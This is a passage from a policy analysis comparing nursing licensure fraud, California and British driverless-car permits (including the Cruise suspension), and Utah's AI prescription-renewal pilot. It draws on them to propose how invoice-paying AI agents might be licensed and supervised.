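The diplomas let people sit the national exam, and many passed. One school owner, Carleen Noreus, was responsible for 2,956 of the diplomas, and about 2,274 of the people who got credentials from her school passed (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty*, 2026). That is roughly 77%. Florida requires nursing programmes to spend at least half their curriculum on hands-on clinical training, which a written exam can't replace. An invoice agent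 might likewise answer every question about fraud correctly and still pay a fraudulent invoice when a supplier is pressing for the money.

The compact widened the damage, because anyone who used a false diploma to get a multistate licence could work in other member states without a further check by their boards. It should also have sped up the response, since the home state could end the holder's right to work in all those states by acting against one licence. But some diploma buyers got licences in California, which is outside the compact, so its board had to deal with them itself.

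Federal agents spent weeks going through more than 10,000 school records to find the buyers. State boards couldn't search the shared data for graduates of a particular school, because compact members must report information such as licence numbers and discipline, but not where the nurse trained. A board would have to match names from the investigation against its own application files.

The state would then have to deal with each nurse individually. The compact leaves hearings to each state's due process law, which generally gives a licence holder notice of the allegations and a chance to answer them. The schools had once been authorised to issue diplomas, so a school's name on an application might not be enough to prove that a nurse had bought hers.

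The prosecutors' two announcements give the numbers of diplomas and convictions, but not how many licences boards withdrew or how long that took. The diplomas attributed to Noreus date from April 2018 to October 2025, even though prosecutors announced the first charges in January 2023. Someone who bought one in 2018 could have treated patients for several years before anyone had reason to check.

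### Why a suspension isn't a punishment

A licensing body that suspects fraud has to decide whether the licence holder can work while it investigates. *Learn why we would revoke or suspend your licence*, British guidance for security guards and others in private security work, describes suspension as a temporary measure that allows time to investigate and "is not a punishment".

| | Suspension | Revocation |
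|---|---|---|
| Typical reason | A charge or investigation for a serious offence | False documents, or failure to meet the licensing criteria |
| When it starts | Immediately | After a warning letter, and automatically after 21 days if the holder doesn't reply |
| During an appeal | The holder can't do licensed work | The holder can keep working, unless the licence is also suspended |
| How it ends | The licence returns, perhaps after retraining, or the regulator moves to revoke it | It is permanent, unless the facts were wrong or a court intervenes |

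Suspension is milder than revocation but takes effect faster, because it only has to be justified by a possible threat to the public or by the public interest, and the regulator can reverse it if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Revocation is a final decision, so the holder gets a chance to respond first. The regulator can also use both, suspending a guard's licence at once and then taking the time it needs to revoke it.

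The guard may still reasonably feel punished, since a suspension can mean months without pay. The US nursing compact explicitly classes suspension as an "adverse action", along with revocation and probation.

An agent loses no wages, so a regulator could suspend it on weaker evidence than it would need to suspend a person. Suspension would still harm the operator and suppliers waiting to be paid, so Firm A should get a quick review and a way to pay urgent invoices by hand. Before the regulator permanently withdraws a licence that many firms rely on, the developer should be able to challenge the test results.

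### Do compacts help nurses move, and do licences protect patients?

Supporters of the compact present it as a remedy for staff shortages. In Alaska, which hasn't joined, one in five registered nurse posts was vacant in 2023, and vacancies took more than three and a half months on average to fill, according to Alaska Public Media's *A bill to simplify nurse licensing is tangled in Alaska politics* (2026). The state's largest nursing union blames the shortages on working conditions and staffing policies and thinks a compact would only hide the problem. In May 2026, Alaska's legislators passed a bill to join compacts for doctors, psychologists and several other professions but left nurses out, according to KTOO's *Healthcare bills spurred by $50B federal program await Alaska Gov. Dunleavy's signature* (2026).

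The best-known study of the compact supports the union's doubts. In *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation*, DePasquale and Stange (2016) used states' different joining dates to compare nurses before and after. With data on more than 1.8 million nurses and other health workers, they found no evidence that joining increased the supply of nurses or their mobility, even in counties bordering another member state, where nurses had the most to gain. The study predates the 2018 version of the compact and the growth of telehealth during the pandemic, so the effect could be larger now.

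Johnson and Kleiner (2020) offer a likely explanation in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, which covers 22 licensed occupations. People whose occupation had a state-specific exam were 36% less likely to move between states than people in other occupations. They found no such gap for occupations with a national exam, which nursing has. Nurses already had portable proof of competence before the compact, so it mostly saved them paperwork and waiting. A shared test for invoice agents might similarly do more for portability than an agreement between regulators that each have their own test.

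Licence counts are a poor guide to how many nurses a state has. Becker's lists the District of Columbia, Alaska, New York, Minnesota and Massachusetts as having the most licensed nurses per head, and the compact isn't in operation in any of them. Visiting nurses need a local licence in these places, which probably inflates the totals. This would also explain why Alaska ranks second in the country but still has so many vacancies.

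Evidence on whether licensing improves the quality of care is mixed. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied midwives between 1900 and 1940, when states and cities introduced licensing laws at different times, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) studied modern limits on nurse practitioners and found that stricter limits raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant mortality or malpractice insurance premiums.

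These findings are compatible. Many early midwives had no formal training, so a basic standard could save lives. Modern nurse practitioners already have advanced training, so an extra restriction adds less. Agents that approve payments are more like the early midwives because they have no common standard yet, so a basic test may be worth requiring. The case for adding further requirements later would be weaker.

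### What a shared register of agents would have to record

A register of agents built on the nursing model would need most of what boards send to Nursys, and some things they don't.

| Entry | For a nurse | For an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, licence number and social security number | Developer, model version, settings and a way to tell copies apart |
| Issuer | The state that issued the licence | The body that issued the licence and can revoke it |
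| Status | Licence type, expiry date and any restrictions | The same, with the kinds of payment the licence covers |
| Local limits | Whether she may practise in other member states | Where a regulator has barred the agent, and why |
| Investigations | Visible only to boards in member states | Visible to regulators, and perhaps to banks in an emergency |
| Corrections | Corrected data and records that a state must expunge | The same, with notice to anyone who relied on the old entry |
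| Evidence | Not part of the required data | Which tests the agent passed, who ran them and on which version |
| Employer or operator | Not part of the required data | Who runs each copy, with start and end dates |

Operation Nightingale shows why the register should record the evidence behind each licence. If a testing firm turned out to be selling passes, a regulator could find every agent the firm had certified in one search and suspend them while they were retested.

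Nursing boards can manage without a list of employers because a nurse can tell them where she works, and she can't be on duty in a thousand hospitals at once. An agent can run at a thousand firms at once, and the regulator would need to know which ones to contact. Firm A's payment limit and account details don't belong in the register because they are part of Firm A's own grant, and Firm B and other outsiders have no reason to see them.

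The register would also have to be much faster than Nursys. Nursing boards have 15 days to report a suspension, and an agent could approve thousands of invoices in that time, so the register would have to notify the banks of an agent's suspension within minutes.

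## Permits for driverless cars in California and Great Britain

A permit for a driverless car covers software that may be driving hundreds of cars at once, which makes it a closer model for AI agents than a nurse's licence. California has regulated these cars under a 2012 law and probably has the world's most developed system for permitting software to act in public. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is mostly not yet in operation, but it separates the developer's duties from the operator's more clearly than California does.

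### California's three permits

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It first tests the cars with a trained driver in the seat, then with the seat empty, and then applies to deploy them, which means offering them for public or commercial use. The DMV adopted a full revision of its rules in April 2026, parts of which take effect in stages, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

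| | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployment without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing needed first | Trials under controlled conditions | 50,000 miles on public roads with a driver | 50,000 miles on public roads without a driver |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable | No end date |
| Fares | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed, with separate permission to carry passengers |
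| Regular reports | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Application fee | 3,600 dollars | 3,600 dollars | 3,275 dollars |

Heavy trucks, which the old rules excluded, need 500,000 miles at each stage. Up to 400,000 of those can be driven in other states if the company files the reports that California would have required.

The manufacturer holds all three permits. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, that term includes anyone who modifies a vehicle by installing self-driving technology, so a software company can be a manufacturer without building cars. The manufacturer must show that it can pay at least five million dollars in damages. Each test driver also needs a separate DMV permit and a clean enough driving record, with no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years.

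With each application, the manufacturer describes its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It also specifies the conditions in which the cars can drive themselves, such as road types, areas, hours and weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer must certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside this domain. Firm A's bank would limit the invoice agent in a similar way by refusing any payment above 5,000 euros, whatever the agent requested.

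Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer reports collisions, system failures, miles driven and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane. Each car must record at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision in a read-only format, and the manufacturer must keep it for three years. These recordings are an audit trail in the strict sense, but they cover only collisions.

To run a robotaxi service, a company needs a deployment permit from the DMV, which regulates how its cars drive. It must also meet the requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the carrying of passengers. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's revision left the CPUC's requirements unchanged.

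### What a software update triggers

A manufacturer needs the DMV's approval before it enables a deployed car to drive on a new type of road or in a new area, raises the car's top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, changes its operating days or hours, removes a restriction such as "not in fog", adds a vehicle model or changes the level of automation. The manufacturer must submit an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, complete at least 25,000 more miles of testing.

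A software update isn't on the list. The manufacturer doesn't need to ask the DMV before replacing the code that controls when the car brakes, provided that the car's approved conditions stay the same. The permit doesn't lapse when the software version changes, but the DMV records each test car's version in the permit application and can ask for the version number after an incident to help investigators work out what happened.

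Manufacturers must supply updates at least once a year, or more often if safety requires it, and must stop privately owned cars from driving themselves until the owners have installed them. If every update needed approval, cars with a known fault would either stay in use or be kept off the road while the DMV reviewed the update. The rules also limit what a company can change under the exemption from approval, because the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if the manufacturer deploys self-driving functions that it didn't disclose.

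The weakness is that an update can change how a car behaves on streets where it already has permission to drive. The list would catch an update that let a car use motorways for the first time, but not one that changed what it did after hitting somebody. That kind of behaviour ended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

### The Cruise collision and what the company disclosed

In August 2023, the CPUC authorised Cruise and its competitor Waymo to operate driverless vehicles in San Francisco, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. The software had wrongly classified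 the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been sensible.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw there ended when the car first stopped, and it learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* for Cruise's driverless testing permit states that the company failed to disclose a manoeuvre that "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". It adds that the omission made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

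Cruise disagreed, and a spokesperson said the company had shared the material proactively and swiftly, according to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to investigate, reported that staff had meant to rely on the video to show officials what had happened. Connection problems had disrupted the video in some of the meetings, and staff hadn't pointed out the dragging. The firm found poor judgment and a hostile attitude to regulators, but didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Even on that more generous account, the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and didn't get the full video until ten days after the meeting.

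### One order for every driverless car

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits, one for deployment and one for driverless testing. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit took effect immediately. CBS News listed the grounds for the two suspensions:

- The cars' performance showed that they weren't safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
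- An act or omission by the company or its staff made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.

The misrepresentation ground is separate from the safety ground, so Cruise would still have had to answer for what it left out even if it had persuaded the DMV that the dragging was a freak event.

KQED reported that Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning and said it would stop all its driverless operations in San Francisco. The permit belonged to the manufacturer and every car depended on it, so nobody had to find or inspect the cars individually. By contrast, a nursing board that discovers thousands of false diplomas, for example, has to deal with each nurse separately.

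The order applied only in California, and Cruise could still test there with safety drivers. Two days later the company voluntarily halted its driverless cars across the United States. The suspension had no end date. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps to complete and said it wouldn't restore the permits until the company had done so, as quoted in GM Authority's *California Suspends GM's Cruise Driverless Operations in San Francisco* (2023).

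In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to replace the part that controlled how they responded after a collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company could complete the DMV's required test miles many times over without having one.

The penalties came later and were small by comparison. Cruise paid 112,500 dollars to settle the CPUC's case in June 2024, and agreed in September to pay 1.5 million dollars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. In November it accepted a 500,000-dollar criminal fine and admitted to filing a false report about the collision. The three penalties totalled about 2.1 million dollars and were for what Cruise told or didn't tell the authorities, not for how the car drove. General Motors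 stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never resumed driverless service in California.

The suspension almost certainly cost Cruise far more than the fines did. The power to stop a whole fleet gives a regulator a strong hold over the company, but officials may hesitate to use such a severe penalty for a minor fault. The 2026 rules give the DMV smaller measures. It can reduce the number of cars, close an area to them, shorten their hours or require a safety driver again, and it lifts the restriction once the manufacturer shows that it has fixed the problem.

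The revision also changed the grounds for suspension. The DMV can still suspend a deployment permit immediately if the manufacturer misrepresents safety information. With 30 days' notice, it can also suspend one if the manufacturer submits incorrect or misleading information of any kind or doesn't answer a request for information. The revision replaced the old ground that the cars are "not safe for the public's operation" with a finding of "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. For testing permits, an imminent hazard is the only ground for acting immediately. A company that misled the DMV during testing would apparently get 15 days' notice unless its cars were also an imminent hazard.

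A manufacturer can ask for a hearing within five days of an immediate suspension of its deployment permit, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The cars stay off the road in the meantime.

### How Britain divides the driver's job

A human driver steers the car, keeps it roadworthy, deals with breakdowns and takes the blame for mistakes. The Automated Vehicles Act divides those responsibilities among different parties and requires separate permission for each.

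**The vehicle** needs an authorisation from the government. To get one, it must pass a self-driving test, which requires that a particular feature can drive it safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road in order to intervene. The authorisation specifies the feature and where and in what circumstances it may drive. The government must write safety principles intended to make cars drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers.

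**The authorised self-driving entity** is the company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and every authorised vehicle must have one. It will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. It must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. After the sale, it must make sure that the vehicle still passes the self-driving test. It would be responsible for an update that made the car unsafe, whether or not anyone had asked for approval.

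**The operator** needs a licence only if the vehicle travels without a "user-in-charge", a person aboard who could take over the driving. This company, called a licensed no-user-in-charge operator in the Act, has to detect and respond to problems during the journey, such as a breakdown or a car blocking an ambulance. If there is a user-in-charge, that person is generally not liable for how the car drives itself.

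Taxi and bus services can also apply for a passenger permit, which lasts up to five years. For a taxi-like service, the government can't grant one without the consent of the local taxi licensing authority.

The Act also covers conduct like Cruise's. It is a crime for a self-driving entity or a licensed operator to give false safety information or withhold it in certain circumstances, and the offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Each company must also nominate an individual who can be personally liable. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms, proposed such offences in January 2022, before the Cruise collision. California relies mainly on the threat to the company's permit, which is faster but does little to deter a company that is already closing its service.

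Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said that small taxi and bus pilots without a safety driver could begin from spring 2026, and that the full Act would take effect in the second half of 2027. In December 2025 it was still collecting evidence on how authorisation and operator licensing should work. There is therefore no British record to compare with California's, and the division of responsibilities has not yet been put into practice.

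### The same driving software under a new operator

Suppose one taxi company uses a developer's driving software, and a second company wants to use it too. The permits the second company needs depend mainly on who will be responsible for the software.

| What the second company wants to do | California | Great Britain, once the Act is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Run the developer's cars, with the developer still responsible for how they drive | The developer's permit continues to apply. The second company needs the CPUC's permission to carry passengers | The vehicle authorisation continues to apply. The second company needs an operator licence and probably a passenger permit |
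| Install the software itself and take responsibility for it | It counts as a manufacturer and has to start with its own testing permit | It has to qualify as the self-driving entity as well as the operator |
| Serve a new city | The developer has to amend its permit, after more testing | The authorisation has to cover the city, and the local authority has to consent to a taxi-like service |

The deployment rules contain no procedure for transferring a permit from one manufacturer to another. No transfer is needed when a car gets a new owner or lessee (an "end user" in the rules), because the permit stays with the manufacturer. The manufacturer must tell end users that they can use the car's self-driving functions only while the permit is valid. If the DMV suspends the permit, the manufacturer must notify all owners and give the reason.

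This lets the second taxi company begin without repeating 100,000 miles of tests, but it also means that the DMV does little to check the company itself. The manufacturer remains responsible for training the remote staff and answering emergency calls, so it has to trust its customer to do this work or do it itself. The CPUC's own rules determine how far its checks fill the gap left by the DMV, and it wrote them for a market where companies such as Cruise and Waymo ran their own cars.

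Under the British Act, the developer would keep its approval, and the second taxi company would have to show the government directly that it could run the service. If the second company ran the service badly, the government could withdraw its licence and leave the first company's taxis on the road. If the software were at fault, the government could suspend the vehicle authorisation and stop both fleets.

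When responsibility is divided, the two companies can blame each other. If a car stops across a junction for twenty minutes, the developer may blame slow remote staff and the operator may blame the software. Each also has only part of the evidence, because the operator hears about the incident and the developer understands the code. The Act lets the government require both to collect and share information, but the regulations will have to specify who reports what. Putting both roles in one company does not guarantee good reporting either, since Cruise was both developer and operator and still failed to give the DMV a full account.

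### Company reports, slow rules and local control

Critics of California's system object that the DMV depends on information from the companies it regulates. The manufacturer counts its own test miles, writes its own safety case and reports its own failures. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that manufacturers should describe how their evidence supports the safety case without submitting all of it, because the full evidence can be long and highly technical. The DMV also stopped requiring reports of every "disengagement", or each time a test car left self-driving mode. Those counts included routine and precautionary takeovers, and the department thought they offered no meaningful insight into safety. Manufacturers now report only the takeovers that follow a system failure.

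The new measure is better targeted, since the old one could make a cautious company look dangerous. But it relies more on the company to judge whether a takeover followed a failure. The DMV's main answer is that it now has other sources of information. It can consult outside experts on a safety case and demand information after a credible report from the police, another agency or the public, including one posted online.

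Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* describes why they wanted one. Officers in San Bruno stopped a driverless car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket, because state law required a human driver. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can use it to start an inquiry. After a traffic stop, the manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. If the officer didn't stop the car, the officer sends a copy directly to the DMV. It would be safer to have officers do that every time, since Cruise's meeting with the DMV showed what can happen when the company controls what the regulator sees.

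R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, a September 2026 opinion piece, calls the state's permitting notoriously slow and bureaucratic. The complaint about slowness has some merit. The DMV opened its draft rules for comment in April 2025 and took a year to adopt them, and heavy trucks couldn't get permits until it had finished. It did ease some of the burden after companies objected, dropping a plan to make truck manufacturers list every route and keeping the two-year term for testing permits.

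Other critics think the state is moving too fast. The Teamsters union sued in August 2026 over the rules that allow driverless trucks, as reported in CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). Days later, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test such trucks, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). Both complaints can be partly right, because a slow process can still produce rules that aren't cautious.

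Local control is harder to settle because companies want to avoid different rules in every city, while cities have to deal with cars that block their fire engines. California leaves the decision to the state, so a manufacturer must notify local authorities before it starts but doesn't need their consent. San Francisco had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand. On the day of the Cruise suspension, the city's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated the call to reverse that expansion and noted that the DMV and the CPUC have overlapping powers.

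The 2026 rules give local officials a narrower power, which may matter more in practice, to declare an area closed in an emergency. The manufacturer must then direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. Britain would let local authorities block a taxi-like service altogether, which gives residents more say but could mean that a company has permission in one town and not the next.

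### What an invoice agent's regulator could borrow

The British division of responsibility fits the invoice agent well. The developer would get the agent authorised and stay answerable for how it decides which invoices to pay. Each operator would need a licence showing that it can supervise the agent, for example by having someone available to stop it and investigate a disputed payment. When the agent moved from Firm A to Firm B, the authorisation would stay in place, and the regulator would need to assess only Firm B. Firm B would still have to grant the agent authority over its money.

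An operator licence may be too demanding for a small firm that wants software to pay its electricity bill. The Act doesn't require a licensed operator when someone in the car can take over, and a regulator could similarly exempt firms where a person approves each payment. Firms that let the agent pay unsupervised would need a licence or have to hire an accounting practice that had one.

For updates, the regulator could start with a list like California's. The developer would need approval before letting the agent handle larger sums, new types of payment or another country's tax rules, but not before fixing a bug. The regulator should probably add replacement of the underlying model to that list, since a new model could treat a suspicious invoice differently even if its payment limit stayed the same. It could let the developer install urgent fixes at once and submit test results within a few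 days. Every payment record should include the agent's version, so that if one version starts paying fraudulent invoices, the banks can block it at every firm and leave the other versions running.

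## Utah's permission for an AI system to renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, which is normally a job for a licensed clinician. The company Doctronic is both the system's developer and its operator. Utah agreed not to enforce certain laws against Doctronic for 12 months, but didn't give the company or its software a licence.

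A renewal is a new authorisation for a medicine the patient already takes. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the health law professor Michelle Mello explains that pharmacists can dispense refills but generally can't renew a prescription. Doctors do much of the renewal work unpaid when patients email them, and many long-term prescriptions change little from year to year. For those reasons, she thinks Utah's pilot deserves serious analysis.

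### A promise not to enforce the law

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it relax specific rules for companies testing AI. The agency that regulates the industry also has to agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which disciplines the state's doctors.

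The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, a signed contract completed in October 2025. The division promises not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice, but only for AI renewals. It also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The agreement also excuses the AI from keeping a medical record for each patient and making it available, as telehealth providers normally must.

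All other law still applies, including federal law and privacy law, and patients keep their right to sue. The agreement also states that the waiver isn't an endorsement of the technology.

Utah's permission is in practice a fixed-term permit for one named company. When it expires, the ordinary ban on unlicensed practice applies again without any official having to act. California's deployment permits for driverless cars, by contrast, are open-ended.

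### How the system handles a request

The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks the patient what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. If they don't, or if the records conflict, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

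The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a treatment, change one or renew a controlled substance, and patients have to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The original list has 192 medicines. The pilot excludes pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, although ibuprofen and several similar painkillers are on the list. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and many antidepressants. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello said most of the medicines are low risk, but officials should watch for the programme growing beyond what they first agreed to.

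### Supervised practice in three phases

Under the agreement, doctors supervise the AI less closely as it gains experience, much as they would a trainee doctor. In Phase One, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase Two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. In Phase Three, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

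The agreement lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum scores for passing. The state has said Doctronic must show consistent safety before it leaves Phase One, so officials must decide what counts as safe.

The 250 in the agreement is a count of patients across the whole system, while Becker's describes 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The list has nine classes, so Becker's version would mean about 2,250 reviews. Under the agreement's version, the AI could finish Phase One having renewed hundreds of prescriptions for blood pressure pills and none for blood thinners. If a person checked an invoice agent's first 250 payments, those might likewise all be electricity bills, so the agent's regulator should count each type of payment separately.

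Even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or about one renewal in 83. After 1,250 cases with no serious errors, that upper limit would fall to 0.24%.

### Reporting, insurance and ways to end the agreement

Doctronic must send the office a monthly report with the number of requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and a random sample of cases. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of, and submit a final report within 30 days of the end. Every decision point goes into a log that others can review.

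The agreement doesn't require insurance, but Doctronic obtained malpractice cover that, according to Becker's, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The company must protect the state against claims arising from the pilot.

Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Doctronic loses its protection as soon as it receives notice, with no right to a hearing first. If the company breaks its obligations, the office can ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan isn't good enough. The agreement has no procedure for recalling renewals already sent, so a patient could still be taking a 90-day supply weeks after the state lost confidence in the system.

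### Results from the company, the state and outside reviewers

Before the launch, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders co-wrote the study, and the consultations weren't prescription renewals. The company has since claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

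About three months into the arrangement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its AI and a doctor disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

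According to later slides from the State of Utah, the reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the system generally erred on the side of caution. This comparison is more useful than a bare percentage because doctors don't always agree about renewals either. But an agreement rate gives the same weight to sending a healthy patient to a doctor unnecessarily as to renewing a drug that has become dangerous.

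In October the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had given the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September, or about a quarter. Handing a case to a doctor is often the right decision, so this isn't an error rate, but it suggests that the pilot has saved doctors less work than its supporters hoped.

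Ten volunteer clinicians have been reviewing the renewals for the state. They flagged 13 for safety concerns where both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. Nobody can calculate a rate without the total number reviewed. The 13 flagged renewals are also compatible with the company's claim of no adverse events, because an unsuitable renewal may do no harm, or the patient may never connect the harm with the renewal.

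### Changed, but with no announced extension

The state has changed the pilot without stopping it. It dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The slides also include outside validation of the company's data, stricter requirements for health records and continuity of care, and new terms and conditions to clarify liability.

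Doctors were still reviewing every order when the Associated Press published *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* in July 2026, but the company expected to move to full automation soon.

It is less clear whether the state has extended the agreement. The 12 months ran from the last signature, so they ended around 24 October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 more months, but had to do so at least 30 days before that date. Nonalgorithmic described the service as running in November, which implies that the state either granted an extension or counts the year from the January launch. Neither Nonalgorithmic nor HealthDay mentions an extension. If the state granted one, the waiver can last until October 2027 at the latest. After that, Utah would have to find another legal basis for the service or let it end.

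### Two proposals to make the AI a practitioner

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks the systems should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. He and his colleagues have proposed licensing clinical AI somewhat as states license practitioners, requiring tests and supervised practice before a system can work more independently.

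The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if the state has authorised it to prescribe and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and the Associated Press reported in July 2026 that state and federal laws still limited prescribing to licensed professionals.

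| | Utah's waiver | Bressman and colleagues' proposal | Healthy Technology Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the permission? | Doctronic | The AI system | The AI system |
| What comes first? | A safety plan, then three phases of review by doctors | Tests and supervised practice | FDA review, plus whatever the state requires |
| Who can discipline whom? | The office can end the company's waiver | A licensing body could restrict or withdraw the system's licence | The state or the FDA could withdraw its authorisation of the system |

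Utah's version has the weakest disciplinary measures. If the AI wrongly renews a prescription while following the agreed procedure, the division has promised not to act against the company for unlicensed practice or against the named doctor. The patient can sue, and the office can end the pilot. A licensing body could take a step short of ending it, such as barring the system from renewing blood thinners until it had passed a new test. Utah has similarly removed drugs from the list, but by changing a contract, without the findings and published record that usually come with professional discipline.

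The bill would deal with the split between state and federal regulators by requiring both to agree. Its weakness is that it sets no examination or supervision period of its own, so a state could authorise an AI after the FDA's review without requiring anything more.

### What the doctors object to

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made, even though it provides for sharing performance results with the state medical board. At a meeting in March, several had said the pilot amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

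The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot, that a doctor was reviewing every refill, and that the office could change or cancel the agreement. It also suggested that the board members should have written their letter in a public meeting. The doctor's review is a fair answer for Phase One, but the board was mainly worried about what happens when that review stops.

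The medical objection is that renewing a prescription can require clinical judgement. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician must then work out whether the drug is the cause. Doctronic replies that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. This is reasonable, because the AI should be compared with what doctors do in practice, and the AI asks more questions than a doctor who only clicks "approve".

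But that doctor can usually see the patient's chart. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues note that public documents don't show that the system can see test results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to health records a condition of the pilot. The stricter requirements in the state's slides suggest the state accepted at least part of the criticism.

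Doctors also ask who is liable. Jaiswal and colleagues found that Doctronic's terms of service deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. The agreement preserves the patient's legal remedies, but the terms of service could make them hard to use. Mello says the courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

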